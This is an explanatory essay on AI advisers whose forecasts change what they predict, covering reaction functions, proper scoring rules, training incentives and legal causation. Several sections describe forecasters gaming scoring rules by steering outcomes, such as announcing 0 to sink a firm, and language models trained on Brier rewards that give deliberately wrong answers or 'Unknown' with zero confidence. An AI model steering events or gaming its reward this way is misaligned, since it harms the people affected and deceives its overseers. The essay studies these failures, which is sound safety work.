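# Telling what an AI predicts from what its answers bring about

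## How can an answer change the outcome it predicts?

An AI adviser is an AI system that affects the world only through people or other systems acting on its answers. It might estimate the chance that a borrower will default or forecast next week's price of a share, but it doesn't make loans or place trades. In AI safety, the field that studies how to keep powerful AI systems from doing harm, the older name for such a system is Oracle AI. *Thinking inside the box*, a 2012 paper on how to control an Oracle AI, defines it as an AI whose only action in the world is to answer questions.

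Designers might confine an AI to answering questions because a system far more capable than people would have great power to steer the future, and its goals might be flawed in ways they had not noticed. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons why this restriction seems to help. The system affects the world only through its answers, and its designers can build it without long-term goals. The idea is still used in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a "Scientist AI" built around a Predictor that estimates the probability that a given statement about the world is true. The reader of its answers need not be a person. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a separate AI agent proposes to deploy a software patch, and the Predictor forecasts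 what such an action would lead to.

An AI that only answers questions can still affect events, because people ask for forecasts in order to act on them. Everitt and colleagues describe a respected question-answering system that predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors then lose confidence in the company, which causes it to go bankrupt. Researchers use the term "performative prediction" for a prediction that changes the probability of the outcome it is about.

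### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

The sociologist Robert K. Merton named the best-known form of the problem in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He imagined a sound, well-run bank in 1932 that becomes the subject of a rumour that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queues alarm other depositors, and within two days the bank is insolvent. Merton contrasted this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. In a footnote he described the opposite case, a prophecy that fails because it changes people's behaviour. He called it "suicidal", but the usual term now is "self-defeating". *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the everyday example of a navigation service that predicts light traffic on a route, which then fills up as drivers switch to it.

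Merton's definition requires the prediction to be false at the start. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, drop that requirement and break the process into four elements, which Merton's bank illustrates:

- Credibility: someone treats the prediction as fit to rely on. The depositors believe the rumour.
- Employment: someone uses it. The depositors withdraw their savings.
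- Employment-sensitivity: the thing predicted responds to that use. A bank's solvency depends on how many depositors withdraw at once.
- Realization: the predicted outcome occurs, and occurs because of the use. The bank fails.

When the first three conditions hold, the prediction affects its own outcome. If it also comes true (realization), it is self-fulfilling. If using the prediction instead prevents the outcome, the prediction is self-defeating. Many performative predictions are neither, since they only make the outcome somewhat more or less likely.

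King and Mertens also point out that a prediction can change the measured outcome without changing the underlying behaviour. Suppose software marks a district as a likely site of crime and the police send extra patrols. The patrols may record offences that would otherwise have been missed, so the recorded crime rate rises although residents behave as before. The software will then look accurate to anyone who checks it against police records.

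### The reaction function

An invented example makes the arithmetic easier to follow. A firm has loans that fall due this year. If its lenders renew them, the firm survives the year with probability 0.7. If they withdraw, it survives with probability 0.2. The lenders read an AI adviser's forecast p, the stated probability that the firm will survive, and renew with probability p. The true probability of survival is therefore

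0.7p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.5p.

If the AI gives no forecast, the lenders renew with probability 0.6, and the firm survives with probability 0.5.

The rule 0.2 + 0.5p is a reaction function. For each forecast p the AI might announce, it gives the true probability of the outcome once the lenders have read that forecast.

| Forecast announced | Chance that lenders renew | True chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
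| none | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 |

An AI that worked out the firm's chances in private would arrive at 0.5, which would be correct as long as nobody read it. Once the lenders read 0.5, they become less willing to renew, and the true figure drops to 0.45. Announcing 0.45 instead lowers it again, to 0.425. Each correction is smaller than the last, and the forecasts settle at 0.4, the solution of p = 0.2 + 0.5p. This is the self-consistent answer, a forecast that is still correct after it is announced. Mathematically, it is a fixed point of the reaction function.

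*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses fixed points, or self-consistent answers, as its standard of honesty for such forecasts. If the announced number can be far from the probability that holds after the announcement, a reader can conclude nothing from it. The paper also shows that only one self-consistent answer exists if changing the forecast always moves the probability of the outcome by at most a fixed fraction, less than one, of that change. The firm example meets this condition, since raising the forecast by 0.1 raises the probability of survival by only 0.05. Other reaction functions have several self-consistent answers, so something else must determine which one the AI reports.

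Even in this simple case, the correct answer is not the one that helps the firm most. The self-consistent answer leaves the firm with a 0.4 chance of survival, worse than the 0.5 it would have had without a forecast. Announcing 1 helps the firm most, raising that chance to 0.7, but it is also the least accurate answer available.

### When a correct public forecast exists

Economists debated this problem long before anyone proposed an Oracle AI. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, his reason was that any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that invalidated it.

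Grunberg and Modigliani studied price forecasts in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and in a paper of the same year Herbert Simon studied election forecasts that draw voters towards the leading candidate or the one behind. They proved that, under mild conditions, a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it. The forecast quantity must be bounded, as a probability is, and the reaction function, which gives the outcome for each published forecast, must be continuous, with no jumps.

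For a single probability, the proof is short. If R(p) is the reaction function, the gap R(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0, because no probability is below 0, and cannot be positive at p = 1, because no probability is above 1. If R is continuous, the gap must therefore be zero for some p from 0 to 1, which means R(p) = p. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate the same argument with a pencil line drawn from the left edge of a square to the right edge, which must touch the diagonal unless the pencil leaves the paper.

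The theorem guarantees that the right number exists but doesn't give a method for finding it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, observes that the forecaster needs to know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast. In the firm's case, suppose the lenders heed the AI's forecast only half the time and otherwise renew with probability 0.6 as before. The probability of survival is then 0.35 + 0.25p, and the self-consistent answer moves from 0.4 to about 0.47. An AI that misjudged its own credibility would therefore announce the wrong number even if it knew everything about the firm's finances.

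Continuity can also fail, and then a self-consistent answer may not exist. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Policy makers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above one half, and otherwise do nothing. Distancing works perfectly, and without it many infections are certain. A forecast above one half therefore lowers the true probability to 0, while any other forecast leaves it at 1, so no announced forecast can be correct, however much the forecaster knows about the disease and the policy makers. In an economy, a correct public prediction may be impossible even without such an abrupt rule. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied Grunberg and Modigliani's question in a model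 of a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even when the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the prediction draws on a very narrow class of data.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can always find valid predictions efficiently, by announcing forecasts and observing what follows, without assuming continuity. This is compatible with the earlier results because Perdomo defines validity differently. He allows the forecaster to randomise and asks for calibration, which means roughly that events given a probability of 0.5 happen about half the time. In the Covid case, a forecaster could toss a coin and announce either 0.49 or 0.51. Infections would then be numerous on about half the occasions, and the forecasts would pass a check that lumps the two numbers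 together, even though each announcement would be badly mistaken about its own occasion. Perdomo himself notes that forecasts can pass demanding calibration tests and explain none of the variation in outcomes. Calibration of that sort is little use to a lender with one decision to make about one firm.

### Observing a forecast and setting one

A reaction function describes how a forecast affects the outcome, which records of past forecasts do not show directly. Suppose that firms with a forecast of 0.2 fail far more often than those with a forecast of 0.6. The low forecasts may have caused failures by frightening lenders, or the AI may have given low forecasts to firms whose accounts were already poor.

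Causal graphs, which use arrows to connect causes to their effects, separate the two explanations. Everitt and colleagues borrow a standard example in which a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, and the alarm leads the security company to call. Someone who hears the alarm has reason to think a burglar is more likely, but someone who sets it off by hand learns nothing about burglars, even though the company will still call. Setting a variable from outside is called an intervention, written do(x), and it affects only what lies downstream of the variable.

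In the firm's graph, the forecast affects the lenders' decision, which in turn affects survival. The accounts affect both the forecast and survival, which creates a second connection between them. Under the intervention do(forecast = 0.2), the AI announces 0.2 whatever the accounts contain, so any change in survival must come through the lenders. The reaction function is the probability of survival under do(forecast = p). Boeken and colleagues define a correct forecast in the same terms, as one that equals the distribution of outcomes that results from announcing it. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, recommends the same treatment for an AI that models the causes of its own answers. Otherwise, such an AI could take the fact that it is about to answer 0.2 as further evidence that the firm is weak.

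### Effect, selection and responsibility

Suppose that the AI announces 0.4, the lenders withdraw and the firm fails. Three separate questions arise.

Whether the answer changed the outcome is a question about the world, and do(x) makes it precise by comparing survival under the announcement with survival under silence. The firm's chance of survival is 0.4 if the answer is announced and 0.5 if it is not.

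Whether an answer changes the outcome is a separate question from whether the AI chose it for that purpose. The second question depends on how the AI arrived at the answer, not on how the lenders react. One system might report 0.4 because it is the self-consistent answer. Another might report 0.4 because its training favoured answers that bring about failures, which could happen if the method of scoring forecasts rewarded them. The lenders would see the same figure and do the same thing. Bengio and colleagues base their design on this difference between predicting an answer's consequences and choosing an answer for its consequences. Heitzig holds that the influence itself doesn't need to be fixed, since people consult an oracle so that its answer will influence them, and that designers should remove the AI's discretion over which answer to give. An AI might also choose a gloomy forecast in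 order to sink the firm, yet have no effect because the lenders never open the message.

Legal responsibility for a harm depends partly on causation, which lawyers split into two parts. A factual cause is usually something without which the harm would not have happened. A legal cause, also called a proximate cause, is a factual cause that the law treats as close enough to the harm to be a basis for responsibility. The second test is needed because every harm has countless factual causes. For example, the decision to found the firm is a factual cause of its failure. The lenders' own choice came between the AI's forecast and the firm's failure, and a later choice can sometimes break the legal link.

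Even the factual test is hard to apply to a forecast. Of 100 firms in the example's position, about 60 would fail after a forecast of 0.4 and about 50 with no forecast. At least ten of the 60 failures are therefore due to the forecast, but the totals do not show which ones. King and Mertens also distinguish transformative prophecies, where the outcome would not have occurred without the prediction, from operative ones, where the prediction brought the outcome about but something else would have done so anyway. They compare the operative kind to a careless bonfire that starts a forest fire shortly before lightning would have started a similar one. On a strict reading of the factual test, the bonfire did not cause the fire, which few people would accept.

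Responsibility is also hard to trace because, in the typical case King and Mertens describe, nobody meant to produce the result. The forecaster treats the firm's prospects as a fact to discover, the lenders treat the forecast as information about that fact, and both overlook their own effect on those prospects. When the firm fails, the forecast looks sound and the lenders' withdrawal looks prudent, so neither party has a reason to check whether it contributed to the failure.

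## When does scoring an AI for accuracy reward it for steering events?

Developers who want an AI adviser to forecast well need a rule that scores each forecast against the outcome that followed. Under the standard rules, an honest forecast scores best as long as it does not affect the outcome. In the firm example, the forecast does affect the outcome, and the same rules favour an answer that is both inaccurate and bad for the firm.

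### Why honesty scores best when forecasts have no effect

In 1950 Glenn Brier proposed a way of scoring probability forecasts that is still commonly used. The Brier loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower loss is better. A forecast of 0.7 that a firm will survive has a loss of 0.09 if the firm survives and 0.49 if it fails.

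If the true probability of survival is q and the forecaster announces p, the expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

On the right-hand side, (p − q)² is the error of the forecast, and q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the outcome is. The second term is 0 when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at even odds. A forecaster who cannot change q can reduce only the first term, so the best report is p = q. If nobody reads the forecast and the firm's chance of survival is 0.5, the average penalty is 0.25 for announcing 0.5, 0.26 for announcing 0.4 and 0.5 for announcing 0.

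A scoring rule is proper if stating one's true belief always gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. All of this assumes that forecasts don't affect outcomes. Boeken and colleagues note that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in a 1956 paper, where neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event.

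### The best-scoring forecast for the firm

Once the lenders read the forecast, the probability of survival is q = 0.2 + 0.5p. Putting this into the formula for the expected loss gives

(0.5p − 0.2)² + (0.2 + 0.5p)(0.8 − 0.5p) = 0.20 + 0.10p.

| Forecast announced | True chance of survival | Error | Unpredictability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
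| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The loss rises with the forecast, so a report of 0 scores best. It beats the self-consistent answer of 0.4, even though that answer contains no error. A report of 0 is wrong by 0.2, which adds 0.04 to the loss, but it frightens the lenders so much that the firm's fate becomes easier to predict, which lowers the loss by 0.08. An AI that reported whatever scored best would cut the firm's chance of survival from 0.4 to 0.2, so 20 more in every 100 such firms would fail.

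The Brier score can reward steering the firm towards survival as well as towards failure. If the firm were slightly stronger, with a reaction function of 0.3 + 0.5p, the expected loss would be 0.30 − 0.10p. The self-consistent answer would be 0.6, but the best-scoring report would be 1, and reporting 1 would raise the firm's chance of survival from 0.6 to 0.8. In both cases the AI gains by pushing the outcome towards whichever extreme is nearer to the self-consistent answer.

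### How far the best-scoring report can stray

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) showed that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world through their forecasts, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in his model. Oesterheld and colleagues then proved more generally that, for every strictly proper scoring rule and every answer strictly between 0 and 1, some reaction function makes that answer the only self-consistent one and yet makes another report score better. This happens even when the forecast's influence is dampened, as in the firm example.

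Such cases are also typical. The error is zero at a self-consistent answer, so a small departure from that answer adds almost no error. The unpredictability is usually still rising or falling at that point, so a small step in the right direction improves the score. The two effects balance at the self-consistent answer only by coincidence. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for smooth reaction functions drawn at random under mild conditions, the probability that a best-scoring answer strictly between the extremes is also self-consistent is zero.

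The size of the distortion depends on how much influence the forecast has. Under their bound for two possible outcomes and the Brier score, the best-scoring report p differs from the resulting probability by at most s × |p − 0.5|, where s is the steepest slope of the reaction function. The slope is 0.5 in the firm example, so the error can be at most 0.25, and it is 0.2. If the lenders heed the AI only half the time, the best-scoring report is 0.45 and the resulting chance of survival is 0.4625, so halving the AI's influence almost removes the distortion.

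Oesterheld and colleagues also looked for scoring rules that would keep the error small. With two outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on the slope can choose a rule that makes the error as small as they like. But the stakes must then vary enormously from one probability to another. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents for accuracy near 1/2. An AI trained that way might forecast badly wherever the stakes were low. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In a simulation with five outcomes and 948 randomly generated linear reaction functions, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it produced was 0.10.

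Boeken and colleagues added a further impossibility result in 2025, for forecasts that give a separate probability for each action the user might take. They also proposed scoring the error alone and leaving out the unpredictability. The person who scores the forecast doesn't know q, but can estimate it if several comparable cases receive the same forecast. If n firms receive the forecast p and a share r of them survives, the score is

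(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1),

where the subtracted part corrects for chance variation in r. Suppose that 100 firms receive a forecast of 0 and 20 survive. The score is about 0.038. If they receive 0.4 and 40 survive, it is about −0.002, which is better, so the self-consistent answer now wins. The method needs at least two outcomes under the same forecast, which rules it out for a firm with no close equivalent. It does remove a second temptation. When several answers are self-consistent, all of them have zero error, whereas under ordinary scoring, as Heitzig notes, a predictor could lower its loss by picking whichever of them suited it.

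### Which kinds of training find it

A scoring rule can reward steering without producing an AI that steers, because the AI may never discover that reward during training. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced terms for this. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the score. It is hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist, and revealed if the learner would come to act on it more often than chance, given enough capacity and experience.

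In the firm example, whether training rewards steering can depend on the training method. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, adjusts a model in small steps, each of which would have reduced its loss on the outcomes already observed. It raises the forecast a little after each survival and lowers it a little after each failure. The average adjustment is proportional to the gap between p and q, so the adjustments cancel out at 0.4. Gradient descent doesn't account for the forecast's effect on the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, repeated training of this kind leads to self-consistent answers. They obtain a similar result for prediction markets in which each trader has little weight.

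In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the system tries various forecasts, and training makes the better-scoring ones more frequent. Low forecasts score better because of how the lenders react to them, so training moves the AI's forecasts towards 0. The method cannot distinguish a score that the AI earned by being right from one that it earned by changing the outcome.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson 2025) describes a hospital case in which gradient descent does not lead to the best-scoring forecast. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is over 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without that care and a 20% risk with it. Gradient descent would never settle, because forecasts above the threshold turn out too high and forecasts below it turn out too low. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, which is just low enough that these patients don't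 get the extra care, and 90% of them die.

Hudson also deliberately built the incentive into training. In a simulation, models forecast the results of eight possible actions for a user who tended to choose the action with the best forecast. Each training step accounted for how the forecast would change the user's choice. The models became more accurate about the action the user chose, because they steered the user towards predictable actions. Their average accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving.

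### Tests on language models

Two recent studies used the Brier score in reinforcement learning for language models. In both, a model answers a question and states its confidence that the answer is right. Because the model also chooses the answer, it can influence the event it is forecasting, which is whether the answer is right. It can get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

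Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, anticipated this and gave the model an extra reward of 1 for each correct answer. If an answer has probability c of being right and the model honestly reports c, the expected reward is c − c(1 − c) = c², so the most likely answer always earns the highest expected reward. On a set of reading questions, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correct answers. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% against 63.0%.

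Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tested what happens without the extra reward for correctness. A small model trained on correctness alone solved 95% of the easy problems in one mathematics set. When trained on the Brier score alone, it solved 0.03% of them, and its accuracy was close to zero on all four sets of questions.

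Another experiment kept the reward for correct answers but doubled the weight of the Brier score. If a model has probability c of answering correctly and reports that confidence honestly, its expected reward is c(2c − 1). This is negative whenever c is below one half, so the model gets a higher reward by giving up on questions it would probably get wrong. On one set of reading questions, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on the easy ones and from 21% to 10% on the hard ones. Accuracy hardly changed on one mathematics set and fell to nearly zero on another. Some models trained under rules of this kind answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

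These experiments show that reinforcement learning can lead a language model to improve its score by changing the event it is forecasting. But the event was whether the model's own answer was correct, and nobody acted on the confidence it stated, so the experiments are not evidence that language models steer people.

The remedy does not work for the firm either. Damani and colleagues' proof assumes that the stated confidence has no effect on whether the answer is right. Adding a reward of 1 whenever the firm survives would make the AI's expected reward (0.2 + 0.5p) − (0.20 + 0.10p) = 0.4p. The AI would then do best to report 1, which overstates the firm's 0.7 chance of survival by 0.3. It would stop sinking the firm only because its developers had rewarded it for the firm's survival, and they had restricted it to answering questions to avoid giving it that sort of goal.

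### Steering that nobody trained for

Most developers would not knowingly train a forecaster on the effects of its own forecasts. Hudson lists four ways in which steering could arise all the same:

- Internal search: the model compares possible forecasts by their expected score and reports the best one, either because its developers built it to do so or because it learned to.
- Selection other than gradient descent: some other process, such as competition between models, favours those with the best scores.
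- Generalisation: a model that learned only from historical data steers once it is in a setting where its forecasts have influence.
- Other training methods: developers create powerful models by some process that does not use gradients.

Krueger and colleagues tested the effect of selecting among learners in two very simple environments. In one, a learner had to predict two random numbers, each averaging zero, so the most accurate prediction for both was zero. Predicting above 0.5 for one number removed the random variation from the other at the next step, making it easier to predict. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often gave up present accuracy to make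 later predictions easier.

In the other environment, a learner played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its immediate reward by half a point and raised its reward in the next round by a full point. The researchers set the learner to value only the immediate reward, so it should always have defected. Again, simple learners defected, and population-based training often produced cooperation. But Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, sometimes produced cooperation even without a population, despite this setting. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, because its current move was usually the same as its last one and it credited the current move with the benefit of the earlier one.

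A simulated news recommender gave similar results. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and changed the mix of users faster. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those from population-based training caused larger shifts than ordinary ones of the same accuracy. Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners between copies of the environment, so that any change a learner made benefited its successor instead. This largely worked in the two simple environments but not in the recommender. All of these learners were tiny, and the researchers had built the opportunity for influence into each environment, so the results show that the mechanism exists but not how often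 it occurs in practice.

The same kind of selection could happen outside a laboratory. Suppose two companies sell forecasts to lenders, each covering its own set of firms like the one in the example. One always announces 0.4 and the other always announces 0. Their average losses will be 0.24 and 0.20, so a customer who compares their published track records will choose the second. A developer who chooses between versions of a model by their accuracy in live use would make the same mistake.

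### What historical data leave open

One reply is that careful credit assignment, the way a training method traces a score back to the behaviour that produced it, removes the incentive. If nobody sees a forecast until its outcome is known, the forecast cannot have improved its score by changing that outcome. The same is true when the AI learns from records older than the AI. For the firm, the expected loss on unread forecasts is (p − 0.5)² + 0.25, which is lowest at the honest report of 0.5. Counterfactual oracles and consequence-invariant training, which a later section examines, build on this idea.

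The reply is correct about what training rewards, provided that developers do not later choose between models by their live results. It does not settle how the AI will behave once people read its forecasts. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, observe that historical data contain no cases in which the AI's own prediction affected the outcome. Models that would treat such cases differently can therefore fit the data equally well. Three models, for example, might all announce 0.5 for the firm during training and earn identical scores, then behave differently after release:

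- The first forecasts what would happen if nobody read its answer. It continues to announce 0.5, although the true figure falls to 0.45.
- The second allows for the lenders' reaction and announces the self-consistent answer, 0.4.
- The third also allows for the lenders' reaction, but announces whatever has the lowest expected loss, which is 0.

Rubi and Johannes call a predictor "consequence-blind" if it ignores the effects of its prediction when choosing what to predict, and "consequence-aware" if it takes them into account. They consider full blindness ideal for safety but unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no way to make training more likely to produce it. They find it more plausible that training will by default produce a myopic predictor, which considers each prediction separately and ignores its effect on later ones. Myopia would rule out long-term schemes to make the world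 more predictable, but it would not stop the model that announces 0, because the only score that forecast improves is its own.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about language models. They argue that a model trained to predict text might be any of several very different things, including a loose collection of rules of thumb, a predictive model of the world, and an agent that seeks accuracy over the long run. They conclude that knowing only that a model learned to predict is not enough to use it safely for anything, because its behaviour outside its training data could be arbitrary. They are still fairly hopeful about predictors, because prediction is a simple objective and may be easier to instil in a model than most others.

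The model that announces 0 may be the least likely of the three, because it has to recognise that lenders will read its forecast, work out how they will react, and then compare possible forecasts by the score each would earn. Training on historical data never rewards the whole sequence. A capable model might learn the first two steps anyway, because records of markets contain many forecasts by other people and the reactions to them. The second model also needs those two steps, and it is honest. The danger comes from the third step, comparing forecasts by score, which is Hudson's internal search. Bengio and colleagues consider whether a process of that kind could emerge during training and pursue goals that training never rewarded. They argue that dangerous predictors are rare among those with the same training loss. If they are right, a developer is unlikely to get one by chance, but could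 not detect it by checking its accuracy on historical data, because all three models score the same there.

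## When does a person's own choice make the adviser not the cause?

When lenders read a forecast of 0.4, the firm's chance of survival falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If the firm fails, a court might still decline to treat the forecaster as a legal cause, because the lenders made their own decision in between. English and American lawyers call a later act that breaks the legal link an intervening act, or *novus actus interveniens*. They disagree about which decisions break the link, and advice is one of the hardest cases.

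### The free, deliberate and informed act

The best-known account comes from two Oxford legal philosophers, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in *Causation in the Law* (1959, second edition 1985). They found that when lawyers and ordinary people trace a harm back to its cause, they usually stop at a voluntary human act or an extraordinary coincidence. In one example, a man throws a lit cigarette into bracken, which catches fire. If an ordinary breeze spreads the flames to a forest, he caused the forest fire. But if the flames are dying and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger caused it, even though the forest would not have burned without the cigarette.

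They write that in criminal law, a second person's free, deliberate and informed intervention normally relieves the first person of responsibility, as long as the second intends to exploit the situation and the two are not acting together.

The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, applied the principle in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* in 2007. Simon Kennedy had prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, who injected himself and died. The Lords held that someone who supplies a drug is never guilty of manslaughter if a "fully informed and responsible adult" freely takes it and dies.

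In *R v. Benjamin Field* (2026), the Court of Appeal reasoned that criminal law generally assumes free will and treats informed adults of sound mind as able to decide for themselves. The law makes exceptions for children, for vulnerable people, and for people who act under duress, necessity, deception or mistake. Outside those exceptions, a person who makes a voluntary and informed decision is the sole cause of that decision.

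The Lords also quoted the criminal lawyer Glanville Williams, who was writing about words rather than drugs. Williams accepted that urging someone to act can make the act much more likely. In his view, it still doesn't cause the act the way a stove causes a kettle to boil, because the other person's decision starts a new chain of causation. His argument is therefore compatible with everything a reaction function measures. The lenders become less likely to renew as the forecast falls, but on his view the decision is still theirs.

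The lenders seem to fit the rule in *Kennedy*. They are professionals, they know they are reading a forecast, and nobody forces them to withdraw. Hart and Honoré's narrower wording fits them less well, since the lenders want their money back and have no wish to exploit the firm's weakness. Hart and Honoré also treated giving someone a reason to act as a separate kind of causal relation that can make the speaker responsible, most clearly when the reason is a threat or a lie.

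### Can advice leave a motive independent?

Michael Moore, an American philosopher of law, has drawn a more detailed test from English and American cases. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causation in the Law*, lists seven conditions that a later actor must meet to break the chain of causation. The right-hand column below applies them to the lenders.

| The later actor must | The lenders |
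|---|---|
| act after the first actor, and so not be a joint causer | Met: they withdraw after reading the forecast |
| do something causally significant for the harm | Met: withdrawal cuts the chance of survival from 0.7 to 0.2 |
| act independently of any motive the first actor supplied | Doubtful |
| be highly culpable, usually by intending the harm and sometimes by recklessness | Not met: they may lawfully refuse to renew, and they only want repayment |
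| move voluntarily, and not while asleep, unconscious or hypnotised | Met |
| be free of threats, natural necessity and legal duty | Usually met, but not by a lender whose regulator requires withdrawal below a set forecast |
| be a responsible agent, and not very young, insane or very drunk | Met by people, but not by lending software |

The culpability condition already prevents the lenders from breaking the causal chain. The adviser can still be held responsible when a reader sensibly acts on a gloomy forecast, but may be relieved of responsibility when a reader uses it to ruin the firm out of spite, because the court then has someone more blameworthy to hold responsible. This puts Moore's list at odds with *Kennedy*, where the heroin user did nothing wrong to anyone else and still broke the chain. Moore's conditions fit harms inflicted by a third person better than harms that people bring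 on themselves.

The condition about motive is harder for an adviser to meet, because the purpose of advice is to give people reasons. On the broadest reading, any advice that changes a decision supplies part of the motive for it. An adviser could then meet the condition only when the advice made no difference and was not a factual cause anyway, so the doctrine would never help an adviser whose advice had an effect. That reading also contradicts Williams, who thought that a person's act is still their own even if someone told them it would pay.

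A narrower reading separates what people want from what they believe. The lenders wanted repayment before the AI adviser existed. Its forecast may change how likely they think repayment is, but it doesn't create their wish for it. An adviser who offered them a bonus for withdrawing would give them a new motive. On this reading, ordinary forecasts pass the test, and bribes and threats fail it.

Performative predictions fall between those two readings. A weather forecaster who warns a farmer of frost gives the farmer a reason to cover the crops but doesn't cause the frost. When an AI adviser announces that a firm has a 0.4 chance of survival, it creates part of the danger it reports. The chance would have been 0.5 if the adviser had said nothing, so the forecast accounts for 0.1 of the risk that now worries the lenders. An announcement of 0 lowers the chance to 0.2, so that forecast accounts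 for 0.3. A lender who withdraws for fear that the others will withdraw is responding to a situation the adviser helped to create. It would be reasonable to say that the adviser supplied that much of the motive, although Moore's list doesn't address the case.

Some lenders may also have withdrawn anyway. They withdraw from 40 of every 100 such firms with no forecast, and from 60 after a forecast of 0.4. Up to 40 of those 60 withdrawals were therefore not caused by the forecast, because the lenders had a sufficient motive of their own. As with the firms' failures, the totals do not show which ones.

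### What a person must know: the Field case

English courts recently disagreed about how much someone must know before a choice counts as informed. The case concerned Peter Farquhar, a retired teacher and university lecturer, who met Benjamin Field in 2012 while Field was a student. Farquhar believed they had a loving relationship and changed his will in Field's favour. *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case*, in Scottish Legal News, reports that Field secretly and repeatedly drugged Farquhar during 2015 and tried to make him believe he was developing dementia.

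In October 2015 Farquhar's cleaner found him dead on his sofa, aged 69. The probable cause of death was whisky combined with Dalmane, a sedative he had been prescribed. Field admitted making the whisky available, and his journal contained what the prosecution described as a plan for murder. Farquhar knew he was drinking whisky, and no addiction limited his ability to refuse it.

At the trial in 2019, the judge told the jury that they could treat Field's giving Farquhar the whisky as a cause of his death even if Farquhar had agreed to drink it. Farquhar's decision would break the chain of causation only if he had known that Field meant the whisky to kill him. The jury convicted Field of murder. *Benjamin Field* (Rhodes, 2026) gives his minimum prison term as 36 years.

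The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction in 2021, relying on an example from Field's own barrister. Someone encourages a weak swimmer into the water by promising to help if anything goes wrong, while secretly intending to let the swimmer drown. The swimmer's choice is uninformed because the false promise conceals how dangerous the swim is. The court thought Farquhar was in a similar position. He believed he was drinking with a partner who would look after him, but Field wanted him dead and would not have called for help. In the court's view, this hidden purpose "changed the nature of the act", so Farquhar had not made an informed decision to drink.

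In 2022 a second panel refused to reopen the appeal. In August 2025 the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, sent the case back to the Court of Appeal, and in April 2026 a third panel disagreed with the first. It held that Field's secret wish for Farquhar's death did not make Farquhar's decision to drink uninformed. The swimmer had relied on a promise of rescue, but there was no evidence that Farquhar was counting on Field to help him, or that he saw any danger in drinking whisky, which he often did. Field had deceived him, but the trial judge had not asked the jury to decide whether the deception led him to drink. In the court's view, Field's part in supplying the whisky did not differ in any legally important way from the drug supplier's in *Kennedy*.

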